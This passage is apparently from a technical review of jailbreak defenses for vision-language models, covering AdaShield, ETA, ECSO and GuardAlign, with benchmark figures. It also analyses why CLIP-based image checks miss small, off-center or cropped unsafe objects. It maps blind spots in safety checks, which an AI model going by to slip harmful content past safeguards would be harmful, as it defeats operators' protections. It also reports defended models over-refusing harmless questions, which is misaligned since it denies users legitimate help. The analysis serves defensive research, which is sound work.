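Most of AdaShield-A's advantage on LLaVA comes from better prompts, and less of it from matching them to the request. When Wang and colleagues picked a stored prompt at random, the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 18.20%, compared with 24.43% for the fixed prompt. Choosing the closest match instead lowered the rate by another three points.

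AdaShield tells the model to use a phrase that the ASR counts as a refusal, so a measure that doesn't depend on phrases is a useful check. Wang and colleagues also had a GPT model judge whether each answer addressed the malicious request. For LLaVA on FigStep, the share of attacks judged successful fell from 87.21% to 35.58% with the fixed prompt and to 22.33% with retrieved prompts. The improvement is therefore real, but the ASR understates how many attacks still succeed. For the undefended MiniGPT-v2 on FigStep, the judge found only 3.33% of attacks successful, compared with an ASR of 95.71%, because the model rarely refused but also rarely supplied the harmful content.

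*MMJ-Bench* (2024), an independent comparison of attacks and defenses, also found large reductions. Across six models, an average of 22.2% of MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded without a defense, 3.5% with AdaShield-S and 2.0% with AdaShield-A. The rates without a defense are much lower than in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### AdaShield on later models

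AdaShield is still a common point of comparison. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety in multi-turn conversations, includes AdaShield's adaptive version among its defenses. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, tested AdaShield on two models from the newer Qwen family and two LLaVA models, using GPT-4o to judge whether each attack succeeded. Each table cell gives the share of successful attacks without a defense and then with AdaShield.

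| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.40% → 2.40% | 38.63% → 8.57% | 45.28% → 32.45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.60% → 3.20% | 42.26% → 10.48% | 48.49% → 35.28% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.60% → 5.60% | 48.63% → 14.29% | 54.34% → 38.49% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.40% → 12.40% | 62.26% → 22.56% | 65.47% → 45.28% |

AdaShield still works well when the harmful words are in the image. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it prevented 93% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded on FigStep, but only 28% on SPA-VL. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harm in SPA-VL comes from how the picture and question relate, which an instruction to look for harmful text and objects doesn't cover well. This is plausible, though many SPA-VL questions are openly harmful as worded, and the fixed prompt also tells the model to consider the request.

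These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, which fine-tunes the model on pictures of threatening scenes. The paper also doesn't make clear which version of AdaShield was tested. It describes AdaShield as adding "adaptive defense prompts" but explains some of AdaShield's failures by its "static prompt".

*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025), a newer prefix method, first uses a safety classifier to find the category of the request. Depending on the category, it then blocks, reframes or forwards the request, with guidance written for that category. Ren et al. report fewer successful jailbreaks across five benchmarks and five models, without a loss of usefulness.

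### What ETA's prefill achieves by itself

Ding and colleagues separately tested ETA's prefill and its search over candidate sentences (five at a time), using LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL. The numbers of unsafe answers in the table are calculated from the percentages and the 265 test items.

| Prefill | Sentence search | USR | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 46.04% | 122 | 7.64 |
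| yes | no | 30.94% | 82 | 8.25 |
| no | yes | 32.08% | 85 | 8.10 |
| yes | yes | 16.98% | 45 | 8.50 |

A four-word prefix beginning "As an AI" removed 40 of the 122 unsafe answers, about as many as the search removed without the prefix, though the search takes much more computation. Using both removed 77. Ding and colleagues attribute the prefix's limited effect to responses that start safe but later turn unsafe, often after the word "However".

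Part of the shortfall may come from unsafe answers that never received the prefill. This would happen if Ding and colleagues kept ETA's rule of intervening only when both the image and the first answer look unsafe. At most about 45 of the 82 remaining unsafe answers could have been missed this way, because answers that ETA doesn't touch would also remain unsafe with the full method. That leaves at least about 77 unsafe answers that received the prefill, and it corrected a net 40 of them. So even under the most favorable assumption, the prefill corrected only about half of the unsafe answers it was applied to.

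The helpfulness score is harder to interpret than the USR. GPT-4-Turbo scores each answer from 1 to 10 under instructions that cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness, relevance and detail. Replacing a harmful answer with a refusal can therefore raise the score. The increase from 7.64 to 8.25 shows that GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers with a prefill higher overall, but not how much of the gain came from usefulness and how much from safety.

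ASR is even less suitable for testing a prefill. Ding and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes "as an ai". If the scored answer includes its prefill, as ETA's algorithm implies, every answer that starts with "As an AI assistant," counts as a successful defense, whatever comes next. Changing the opening to "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" would not solve the problem, because both are also on the list.

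### Which opening works best?

Ding and colleagues compared "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "As an AI assistant" as safety prefixes. They conclude that "As an AI assistant" gives more helpful answers while remaining safe. Their evidence is sample answers to two harmful requests, and they report no unsafe rates for the other two prefixes. The samples also come from the full method, so the sentence search had already filtered out worse continuations.

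When asked about defeating car alarms, the model given the prefix "I cannot" declines to give specific methods, but then offers to discuss "general tactics that skilled thieves might employ" and describes ways to disable an alarm. This late reversal happened even though the search had several candidates to choose from for each sentence. After "I'm sorry", the model refuses and encourages lawful behavior. Only "As an AI assistant" leads to both a refusal and tips on protecting a car.

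The other request is for ways to use an image to spread disinformation and hatred. All three openings lead to safe answers. The answer that starts with "I'm sorry" refuses and offers help with something else. The other two also recommend ways to reduce division, such as open dialogue.

Grammar may explain the difference. "I cannot" and "I'm sorry" commit the model to declining something in its first sentence, while "As an AI assistant," can lead into a refusal, a warning or related advice. That could also make it less reliable, since the sentence can just as easily continue with a harmful answer. Two examples are too few to tell how often that happens, or whether "I cannot" usually leads to late reversals.

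### What happens to harmless requests

A safety prefix can cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request or gives a less useful answer. For prompt prefixes, the effect varies widely between models. The table shows the scores that Wang and colleagues measured on MM-Vet, where higher is better.

| Model | No prompt | AdaShield-S | AdaShield-S without its last sentence | AdaShield-A |
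|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.8 | 35.2 | 29.8 | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | 50.0 | 45.9 | 14.3 | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B | 14.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 13.9 |

With the fixed prompt, MiniGPT-v2 lost about nine-tenths of its score. Its ASR of 0% is therefore unimpressive, because the model had largely stopped answering questions of any kind. Without the prompt's last sentence, which tells the model to carry out the request, CogVLM's score fell from 45.9 to 14.3.

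AdaShield-A's scores on MM-Vet are close to those of the undefended models. MM-Vet questions don't resemble the stored attacks, so most of them presumably receive no prompt, and the wording of the prompts probably has little effect on the scores. Harmless questions that do resemble a stored attack could be refused. For example, one stored prompt instructs the model to begin with "I am sorry" and offer no suggestions on financial questions. A user with an ordinary question about a savings chart might receive this refusal if the request were similar enough to a stored attack.

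Yang and colleagues found that models with AdaShield refused between 24.82% (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 30.85% (LLaVA-1.6-7B) of MM-Vet's harmless questions. They give no refusal rates for the undefended models, but the same models refused only 1.82% to 3.45% after the competing fine-tuning. Most of the refusals with AdaShield therefore come from the prompt, unless the fine-tuning removed many that the undefended models would have made. Rates this high suggest that Yang and colleagues used the fixed prompt, since AdaShield-A's similarity threshold should have left most of these questions without a safety prompt.

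AdaShield's refusals are also uninformative. Yang and colleagues scored answers to the attacks for qualities such as politeness, willingness to help and amount of information. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the average score was 0.11 without a defense and 0.04 with AdaShield. They attribute the lower score to the bare "I am sorry" that AdaShield's prompt specifies. A user whose harmless question triggers this response doesn't learn what the problem was or how to rephrase the question.

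There is no measured refusal rate on harmless requests for ETA's prefill. Ding and colleagues use the question about preventing crime to illustrate how ETA avoids over-refusal, but ETA never uses the prefill on that question. A test on TextVQA gives some indication of what happens when it does. When the image check alone triggered the prefill and the sentence search, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 58.20% to 55.52%. If the check flagged 4.44% of the questions, and these were about as difficult as the rest, then flagged questions that the model would normally answer correctly made up about 2.6% of the test. The loss of 2.7 points would mean that nearly all of these correct answers were lost.

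That estimate probably exaggerates the harm to users. The correct answers in TextVQA are single words or short phrases, so a response that begins "As an AI assistant," can contain the right word and still be marked wrong. The choice of prefix should matter here too, because when the check flags a harmless request, the model can still answer after "As an AI assistant," but "I cannot" makes it start with a refusal.

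## How are the image check and the prefix combined, and at what cost?

With ETA, the model loses very few correct answers on TextVQA because ETA lets it write a normal answer first, and uses the prefill only if separate checks find both the image and that answer unsafe.

### ETA's algorithm

ETA handles a request in this order:

1. CLIP scores the image against the sentence about unsafe content. A score of 0.16 or more flags the image.
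2. The vision-language model answers the request as usual.
3. A reward model scores the answer. A score of 0.06 or less flags the answer.
4. If the image or the answer passes its check, the user receives the normal answer.
5. If neither passes, ETA discards the answer and starts a new one with "As an AI assistant,".
6. The model writes five candidates for the next sentence and ETA keeps the best one. This repeats until the answer is complete.

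A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to score the quality of answers. ETA uses ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters and takes only text as input. When the harmful words are in the image, the text of the request looks harmless, so a refusal looks unhelpful and can score lower than a harmful answer.

Ding and colleagues therefore replace the user's question with a fixed instruction to give a response "without any safety issues". Under this instruction, the reward model should give low scores to directions for harmful activities, and high scores to refusals that come with helpful advice and to responses that are only a word, number or phrase. On MM-SafetyBench, this wording separated the scores of harmful and harmless answers more clearly than the original questions did.

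However, the reward model now receives neither the question nor the picture, so it can fail to detect an answer that is harmful only in context. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of two people and asks which one looks like a criminal. The reply "The left one" could be harmful, but the instruction is to give it a high score because it is a short phrase.

### How the sentence search chooses

The search balances safety against relevance to the image. If $R$ is the reward model's score, $S$ is the CLIP score and $o_i$ is a candidate for sentence $i$, the candidate's total score is

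$$\text{score}(o_i) = R(o_1,\dots,o_i) + \alpha_i\, S(x, o_i), \qquad \alpha_1 = 0, \quad \alpha_i = \tfrac{1}{i} \text{ for } i \ge 2.$$

The reward model scores the whole answer so far, including the prefill, while CLIP compares only the new sentence with the image $x$. For the first sentence of the answer, only the reward model's score counts. CLIP's score has a weight of one half for the second sentence and one fifth for the fifth.

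For example, suppose candidate A gives advice about the car in the picture, with a reward score of 0.10 and a CLIP score of 0.20. Candidate B is a general remark about obeying the law, with a reward score of 0.14 and a CLIP score of 0.10. For the second sentence of the response, A gets $0.10 + 0.20/2 = 0.20$ and B gets $0.14 + 0.10/2 = 0.19$, so ETA keeps A. For the fifth sentence, with the same scores, A gets $0.10 + 0.20/5 = 0.14$ and B gets $0.14 + 0.10/5 = 0.16$, so ETA keeps B.

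Ding and colleagues tested the search with and without the CLIP term on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Adding the term raised the helpfulness score given by GPT-4-Turbo from 8.38 to 8.50, while unsafe answers on SPA-VL went from 44 to 45 out of 265. A difference of one answer is too small to show that the term reduces safety. It could still do so, because a sentence that describes a picture's unsafe content also matches the picture well.

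The search works sentence by sentence partly because of CLIP's 77-token limit. It always keeps the best of the five candidates, even if all five would fail the answer check. ETA doesn't check the finished answer again, so an unsafe sentence can remain in it if the model generates no better candidate.

ETA checks both the input image and the model's answer, and its search controls every sentence of the replacement answer. Zhu and colleagues classify ETA as an input-side defense, which leaves out half of the method. For text-only requests, Ding and colleagues drop the image check and rely on the answer check.

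This makes ETA harder to deploy than a prompt prefix. The operator needs the access that a prefill requires and must also run a reward model larger than LLaVA-1.5-7B itself. Users can't watch the answer appear word by word when the image is flagged, because ETA may discard the answer at the end. If the image passes its check, the answer check can't change the outcome. An operator could then skip it and show the answer immediately, but the published algorithm scores every answer.

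### When should the defense intervene?

Ding and colleagues compared four rules for triggering the prefill and search on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Trigger | USR on SPA-VL | Unsafe answers out of 265 | TextVQA accuracy | Mis-evaluation rate | Wrong interventions per 10,000 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 46.04% | 122 | 58.20% | – | – |
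| Image check alone | 12.45% | 33 | 55.52% | 4.44% | 444 |
| Answer check alone | 13.21% | 35 | 57.57% | 1.76% | 176 |
| Either check | 11.70% | 31 | 55.11% | 5.98% | 598 |
| Both checks (ETA) | 16.98% | 45 | 58.15% | 0.34% | 34 |

The last column assumes that "mis-evaluation" means flagging a harmless request. Ding and colleagues don't define the term, but their figures fit this meaning. The share of requests that at least one check flags should equal the two separate shares minus their overlap, or $4.44 + 1.76 - 0.34 = 5.86\%$, which is close to the reported 5.98%. TextVQA accuracy also never falls by more than the mis-evaluation rate, as expected if each wrong intervention can lose at most one correct answer. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ECSO, reports a similar rate and defines it. The paper treats every request in a set of ordinary benchmarks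 as harmless and counts any detection of harm as a false alarm.

ETA's rule, which requires both checks, leaves 12 more unsafe answers than the image check alone but avoids 410 wrong interventions per 10,000 harmless requests. This trade is better when fewer requests are harmful. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful and these rates held, the image check alone would prevent about 4.5 more unsafe answers than ETA's rule and cause about 406 more wrong interventions, or roughly 90 for each unsafe answer prevented. If half the requests were harmful, it would cause slightly less than one extra wrong intervention for each unsafe answer prevented.

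The answer check is the better choice for a service that uses only one check. It leaves slightly more unsafe answers than the image check but makes fewer than half as many wrong interventions. In the example with 100 harmful requests, replacing ETA's rule with the answer check alone would cause about 37 wrong interventions for each additional unsafe answer prevented.

TextVQA probably makes the answer check look more accurate than it is, though. Its correct answers are words or short phrases, which the reward model is instructed to score highly. Explanations or stories of several paragraphs don't get this advantage, so the answer check might wrongly flag more of them. The mis-evaluation rate of 0.34% for both checks together is probably too low for the same reason.

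The small differences in unsafe answers are also unreliable. Compared with ETA's rule, the image check alone prevented 12 more unsafe answers and the answer check alone prevented 10 more. The requests that only the image check flags are different from those that only the answer check flags, so intervening on either flag should have prevented all 22 and left 23 unsafe answers, but it left 31. This is probably because the search samples its candidates at random, so the same request can turn out differently in another run. Given this discrepancy of 8 answers, the difference between 33 and 35 means little, and even the 12-answer gap is uncertain.

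Like the image threshold, the answer threshold lets operators trade accuracy for safety. Raising it makes ETA intervene more often.

### ECSO: answering again without the image

ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") also waits for a normal answer, but then has the vision-language model judge that answer itself, without CLIP or a reward model. Gou and colleagues based this on an experiment with 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them unsafe according to GPT-4 and a manual check. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether each answer was harmful, it was right more than 95% of the time. So a model may recognize harm in an answer that it wrote itself.

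If $F$ is the model, $v$ the image and $q$ the request, ECSO runs up to four steps:

$$\tilde{y} = F(v, q), \quad s = F(v, P_{\text{judge}}(q, \tilde{y})), \quad c = F(v, P_{\text{caption}}(q)), \quad y = F(\varnothing, P_{\text{answer}}(c, q)).$$

The model writes an answer $\tilde{y}$. It then takes the request and the answer as input and outputs a yes-or-no verdict $s$ on whether the answer is harmful, unsafe or unethical. If the verdict is no, the user receives $\tilde{y}$. If it is yes, the model writes a caption $c$ of the image and then a new answer $y$ from the caption and the request, without the image.

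The caption prompt includes the request so that the caption covers the relevant details. In one example, a question depends on the positions of two elephants. When the prompt includes the question, the caption mentions their positions and the model answers correctly, whereas a general caption omits the positions and the model answers incorrectly.

On the variant of MM-SafetyBench with generated pictures and printed phrases, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers to 86.4%. Gou and colleagues list the average without ECSO as 32.1%, but their results for the eight categories average 48.8%, which matches the 37.6-point gain they report. They left out the other five categories because language models did poorly on those even without images.

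Gou and colleagues' test on VLSafe suggests that removing the image accounts for only a small part of ECSO's effect there, although they argue that it is what restores the model's refusals. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless answers in about 20% of cases without a defense and 91.8% with ECSO. When the model received the caption but also kept the image, the share was still 85.6%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something else, possibly the final prompt, which tells the model to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way" and is thus a prompt prefix. Removing the image mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the image contains the harmful words.

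ECSO can fail at judging its own answer or at producing a safe second one. Ding and colleagues helped separate these causes by keeping ECSO's self-judgment but replacing its captioning with ETA's prefill and search. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the attack that combines a noise image with a text suffix. The unsafe rate was 95% with ordinary ECSO, 25% with the combination and 22.5% with full ETA. If the set has 40 prompts, these rates correspond to 38, 10 and 9 unsafe answers.

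The model caught most of its unsafe answers when it judged them, and ECSO failed mainly when the model answered again without the image. This makes sense because removing the image leaves the suffix in place, while ETA's prefill prevents the opening that the suffix is meant to produce.

In the same experiment, ETA's checks gave better results on harmless questions. On MMBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.69 with full ETA, 64.08 with the combination, and 64.60 without a defense. InternVL-Chat kept its original score of 65.21 with full ETA but fell to 63.76 with the combination.

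### Running time on harmless requests

Ding and colleagues measured the average time per answer on MMBench and ScienceQA, two sets of harmless questions.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | InternVL-Chat, MMBench | InternVL-Chat, ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.23 s | 0.22 s | 0.52 s | 0.35 s |
| ETA | 0.28 s | 0.36 s | 0.64 s | 0.44 s |
| ECSO | 0.48 s | 0.38 s | 1.44 s | 0.62 s |

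ETA adds 0.05 to 0.14 seconds per answer, an increase of 22% to 64%. The percentages are this high because both benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that need only very short answers. The relative increase should be smaller for longer answers, because the reward model can process a finished answer much faster than the vision-language model can generate it.

The main cause of ECSO's delay on LLaVA-1.5-7B is probably the self-judgment, which requires another pass through the model for every request. For a multiple-choice question, a yes-or-no verdict should take about as long as the answer itself, which would double the time from 0.23 to 0.46 seconds, close to the measured 0.48. Ding and colleagues instead attribute ECSO's longer times to false alarms, which lead to unnecessary captions and second answers. False alarms can't explain much of the delay for this model, because Gou and colleagues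 found that it wrongly judged only 1.23% of its MMBench answers harmful. Even if captioning and answering again took four seconds, this would add an average of 0.05 of the 0.25 seconds that ECSO added.

False alarms may matter more for other models. The false alarm rate was 4.24% for ShareGPT4V-7B on MMBench and 4.59% for Qwen-VL-Chat on MM-Vet. An operator could save time by returning a fixed refusal whenever the model flags an answer. In Gou and colleagues' test with LLaVA-1.5, this lowered the MMBench score only from 64.18 to 63.83, because the model rarely flagged its answers to harmless questions.

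### Running time on harmful requests

The timing is very different when most requests are harmful. Zhu and colleagues measured how long LLaVA-1.5-7B took on two complete sets of harmful requests. The seconds per request are the total time for each set divided by its number of items.

| | SPA-VL, total | SPA-VL, per request | MM-SafetyBench, total | MM-SafetyBench, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
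| No defense | 37 min | 8.4 s | 5 h 2 min | 10.8 s |
| ETA | 2 h 30 min | 34.0 s | 13 h 40 min | 29.3 s |
| GuardAlign | 42 min | 9.5 s | 5 h 28 min | 11.7 s |

ETA takes about four times as long as the undefended model on SPA-VL and 2.7 times as long on MM-SafetyBench. Delays are shorter on harmless questions because the requests differ in how often they trigger the search and how long the answers are. Both sets of measurements used the same type of graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Without a defense, an answer takes 8.4 seconds on SPA-VL and 0.23 seconds on MMBench.

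ETA's average extra time is approximately

$$t_{\text{extra}} = t_{\text{checks}} + p\, t_{\text{search}},$$

where $p$ is the share of requests that fail both checks. On TextVQA, $p$ was 0.34%. On SPA-VL, it must have been at least 29%, since ETA reduced the number of unsafe answers by 77 out of 265.

The search is slow because the model generates much more text than the user sees. For an answer of six sentences with 20 tokens each, the model first generates 120 tokens that ETA discards. It then generates five versions of each sentence, which adds 600 tokens and brings the total to six times that of a normal answer. The reward model also has to score 30 partial answers. Generating the five candidates in parallel can reduce the waiting time, but not the total computation.

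In the two sets of measurements, ETA added 0.1 seconds to a harmless request and 25.6 seconds to a harmful one. As a rough estimate for mixed traffic, ETA would add an average of 0.36 seconds per request if 1% of requests were harmful, and about 2.7 seconds if 10% were. In the 1% case, harmful requests would account for almost three-quarters of the added time. An attacker could therefore increase a service's computing costs by sending many unsafe requests, even if ETA blocked every harmful answer.

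GuardAlign doesn't need to generate and discard a first answer or run a search. Zhu and colleagues state that its image detection adds no computational overhead, but the complete method took 14% longer than the undefended model on SPA-VL and 9% longer on MM-SafetyBench, or about one extra second per request.

These two benchmarks favor GuardAlign over ETA because they contain only harmful requests. GuardAlign screens every image in detail, so it may also slow down harmless requests. If it added 1.1 seconds to every request, as it did on SPA-VL, ETA would be faster on average whenever fewer than about 4% of requests were harmful. This threshold is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues report no running times on harmless benchmarks, where GuardAlign's overhead could be lower.

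ECSO's slowdown also depends on how much of the traffic is unsafe, since it was much larger on unsafe images in the SafeCLIP tests. Two later papers report very different slowdowns. *DefenSee* (2025), which proposes a defense against multimodal jailbreaks, reports an average of more than 15 seconds with ECSO and about 5.15 seconds without a defense. *AVERT* (2026), a paper on malicious instructions hidden in images, reports 2.69 seconds per input with ECSO on Qwen2-VL and 2.00 seconds without a defense. The models and hardware differ, so traffic is probably not the only reason for the gap.

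A fixed prompt prefix such as AdaShield's is the cheapest option. *DefenSee* found that both versions of AdaShield added very little time.

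## Why does CLIP miss unsafe content in cluttered scenes?

CLIP reduces the whole image to one embedding, which the check compares with the embedding of a sentence. This takes little compute, but it makes small unsafe objects easy to miss. If a photo shows a pistol on a crowded desk, its embedding also represents the lamp, the papers and the wall behind them, and the CLIP score depends on how much the pistol contributes to that embedding.

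### One embedding for everything in view

Suppose an unsafe object alone would have the embedding $o$, and the rest of the scene alone would have the embedding $b$. Both have length 1, and they are orthogonal, meaning that their cosine similarity is 0. ETA's sentence about unsafe content has a cosine of 0.30 with the object and 0.10 with the background. If the embedding of the full picture were a simple mixture, with weight $w$ on the object and $1-w$ on the background, its score would be

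$$S(w) = \frac{0.30\,w + 0.10\,(1-w)}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}.$$

Dividing by the length of the mixture gives a score of $0.14/0.825 \approx 0.17$ with a weight of 0.2 and $0.12/0.906 \approx 0.13$ with a weight of 0.1. ETA's threshold of 0.16 lies between the two scores.

| Weight of the unsafe object | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (object alone) | 0.30 | flagged |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | flagged |
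| 0.2 | 0.17 | flagged |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | passes |
| 0 | 0.10 | passes |

CLIP misses the object once its weight falls below about 0.175. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 would catch it at a weight of 0.1, but the same scene scores 0.10 with nothing unsafe in it. Many harmless scenes that match the sentence slightly better would also score above the threshold.

Real embeddings do not mix this simply, but there is a theoretical reason to expect something similar. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for an embedding of a two-object picture that is similar to both objects and dissimilar to everything else. Under simplified assumptions, the best choice is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, rescaled to length 1. Extending this to $n$ unrelated, equally prominent objects divides each object's similarity to its own description by $\sqrt{n}$. If the description had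 no similarity to the other objects, a cosine of 0.30 would fall to 0.21 with two objects and 0.15 with four.

This result applies to an ideal embedding space, and trained CLIP models differ from it. The image encoder combines patches through many layers of attention, so an object's weight depends on more than its share of the picture's area. Image embeddings also tend to point in similar directions, so the embedding of a real background is rarely orthogonal to that of the object. The surroundings can also raise the score. A small pistol in a scene of people lying on the floor with their hands up may score higher than the pistol alone, because the people also fit the word "violent". Clutter is likely to hide unsafe content mainly when the rest of the scene looks harmless.

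### Overlapping scores on SPA-VL

Zhu and colleagues plotted CLIP scores for safe and unsafe images from SPA-VL and found that the two groups overlapped, so no threshold could separate them completely. Ding and colleagues had found a clear gap between their two groups, but those groups also differed in style, which probably matters less among SPA-VL's web pictures.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the overlap to pictures with many elements, whose whole-image embeddings include irrelevant content such as the background. This is plausible, but the plot doesn't separate clutter from other possible causes. SPA-VL also covers 53 categories of harm, far more than are listed in ETA's sentence, and some of its harm depends on the question. Both would produce low scores for "unsafe" items even if every picture showed a single object on a plain background.

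The check is still of some use on SPA-VL despite the overlap, since it must have flagged most of the pictures that had led to unsafe answers.

### Large and central objects dominate

Research on ordinary objects provides more direct evidence about clutter. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) created about 190,000 images with 3D software so that they could control the size of each object. Each image showed two to five objects from a set of 72 everyday objects. In one experiment, each image contained one large object and three small ones. The researchers compared each image's CLIP embedding with those of single-object images and recorded which object appeared in the closest match.

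They repeated the test on COCO photographs, comparing them first with pictures of single objects and then with object names. The table shows how the matches divided among the four objects.

| CLIP model and test | Large object | Small object 1 | Small object 2 | Small object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, created images | 65.22% | 17.39% | 8.70% | 8.70% |
| LAION-trained, created images | 85.45% | 6.36% | 5.45% | 2.73% |
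| OpenAI, COCO photographs | 43.02% | 28.82% | 17.13% | 11.03% |
| OpenAI, COCO photographs and object names | 51.49% | 24.87% | 13.68% | 9.97% |

With no size bias, each object would receive about 25% of the matches. The last row is closest to an image check because it compares a photograph with text. In that row, the large object received about five times as many matches as the small object with the fewest.

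Abbasi and colleagues suggest that large objects dominate because they fill more patches and so contribute more to the CLS summary token. In 8,000 images with one large and two small objects, the CLS token did give more attention to the large one.

These percentages don't directly measure the miss rate. In this experiment, an object had to match better than all the others, whereas in an image check the score only has to reach a threshold. A knife could match less well than a dining table and still raise the score above 0.16.

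An object's position matters as well as its size. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP models on photographs of an object placed on, under or beside a table or chair. The models matched each photograph to one of four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both, or something absent from the picture. The correct answer was always "both". OpenAI's larger model, ViT-L/14, was correct in 94.2% of cases when the object was on the furniture, near the center of the image, but in only 76.7% when it was beside or under the furniture. For the smaller ViT-B/32, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 31.9%.

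An object under a table may also be harder to see, so Chew and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They placed objects of a fixed size in either the central cell or the outer ring of a grid, on textured backgrounds. Accuracy was still lower in the outer ring. Making the objects larger raised accuracy but did not close the gap.

Chew and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost. In one example, they broke down a picture's embedding into a weighted list of concepts. "Dog" was among the main concepts when the dog was at the center of the picture, but not when it was near the edge. In attention maps of another scene, the CLS token concentrated on the table, while other tokens still attended to a bottle and a socket. They conclude that the encoder detects off-center objects but loses them when it condenses the image into one embedding.

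Drawing red boxes around objects helped some models but is not a general remedy. It raised off-center accuracy from 35.1% to 69.0% for EVA02 ViT-L/14, another model in the CLIP family. But it left OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 76.7% and lowered that model's accuracy on central objects to 87.6%.

Adding objects to a scene also degrades the information in CLIP's embedding. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes simple classifiers trained to recover each object's attributes from embeddings of computer-generated scenes. They were about 90% accurate with two objects and about 60% accurate with many, still well above chance. Some detail therefore survives, and a trained classifier might use information that is missed when the embedding is compared with one fixed sentence.

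Training probably contributes to these biases. Abbasi and colleagues examined 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, a public dataset used to train some CLIP models, and found that captions usually mention the largest object early. *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted*, published by the Quebec AI institute Mila, attributes CLIP's focus on prominent objects to short, simple captions. Training on a caption such as "my new desk" does little to teach the model to represent a knife lying on the desk.

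*Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that the ten categories CLIP recognized most easily were prominent or had little connection to other categories, while the ten hardest were inconspicuous or usually appeared alongside other things.

A vision-language model can detect an object that the image check misses, even if both use the same vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch embeddings, whereas ETA's check uses one embedding of the whole image. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2025) attributes such models' better perception partly to these patch embeddings, and partly to position information and the prompt's influence on which parts of the image count most. So a user could ask LLaVA about a small weapon in the corner of a photograph that passed the check.

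But compression into one embedding is only part of the explanation. The same study converted these models into CLIP-like encoders with further contrastive training, and they still outperformed CLIP when judged by cosine similarity. A better encoder can evidently keep more detail in an embedding of the whole image.

### Resolution and cropping

Resizing an image for the encoder can also remove detail from an object. Suppose a pistol covers 300 by 200 pixels of a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph. Shrinking the photograph's shorter side to 336 pixels, the input size of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, leaves the pistol about 34 by 22 pixels. That is the area of roughly four of the encoder's 576 patches, or 0.7% of its input.

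The standard preprocessing that Chew and colleagues describe also crops the image to a central square. For an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, this removes 420 pixels from each side, or 44% of the picture. An image check that uses this procedure can't detect anything in the removed strips, although a vision-language model that receives the full image still can.

Higher resolution does not reliably solve the problem. Chew and colleagues found that a 336-pixel version of ViTamin-L raised off-center accuracy from 57.8% to 67.1%, but the 336-pixel version of EVA02 ViT-L/14 scored 33.5%, slightly below the standard version's 35.1%. More pixels make a small object clearer, but the final embedding still has to represent it along with everything else in the image.

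### The same objects in a different relation

Whether a picture is violent often depends on how the things in it relate to each other. A picture of a cook slicing onions and a picture of an attacker threatening someone may both show a person with a knife. To tell them apart, CLIP has to represent what the person is doing with the knife, which it does poorly.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, gave models a photograph and two captions that differed only in word order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The test had 23,937 cases about relations and 28,748 about attributes, such as whether the cat is crouched and the door open, or the reverse. CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations, 61% on verbs and 62% on attributes, where guessing would give 50%.

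Clutter can't explain these results, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose cases where both objects were fairly large and cropped the photographs closely around them. They argue that contrastive training rarely requires CLIP to learn how objects relate. The wrong captions in a training batch usually describe entirely different pictures, so recognizing the objects is enough to find the right one. When they shuffled the words of captions or rearranged pieces of images, most models became only slightly worse at matching images to captions.

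This weakness can cause both misses and false alarms. If CLIP associates "violent" mainly with knives, the cook may score too high, and an assault without an obvious weapon may score too low. These are inferences, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested captions of ordinary scenes, not ETA's sentence.

The image patches contain some of the missing information. Kang and colleagues trained a small network on the similarities between every image patch and every word of a caption. On a four-option test of spatial relations, the network scored 63.7%, compared with 30.5% for the underlying CLIP model.

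### Text inside the image

The attacks in FigStep are requests written on a plain background, so no clutter hides them. In the results Zhu and colleagues list, ETA reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe responses to these attacks from 58.60% to 7.80%. If FigStep has 500 items, unsafe answers fell from 293 to 39. ETA replaces an answer only after flagging the image, so it must have flagged at least about 254 of these images.

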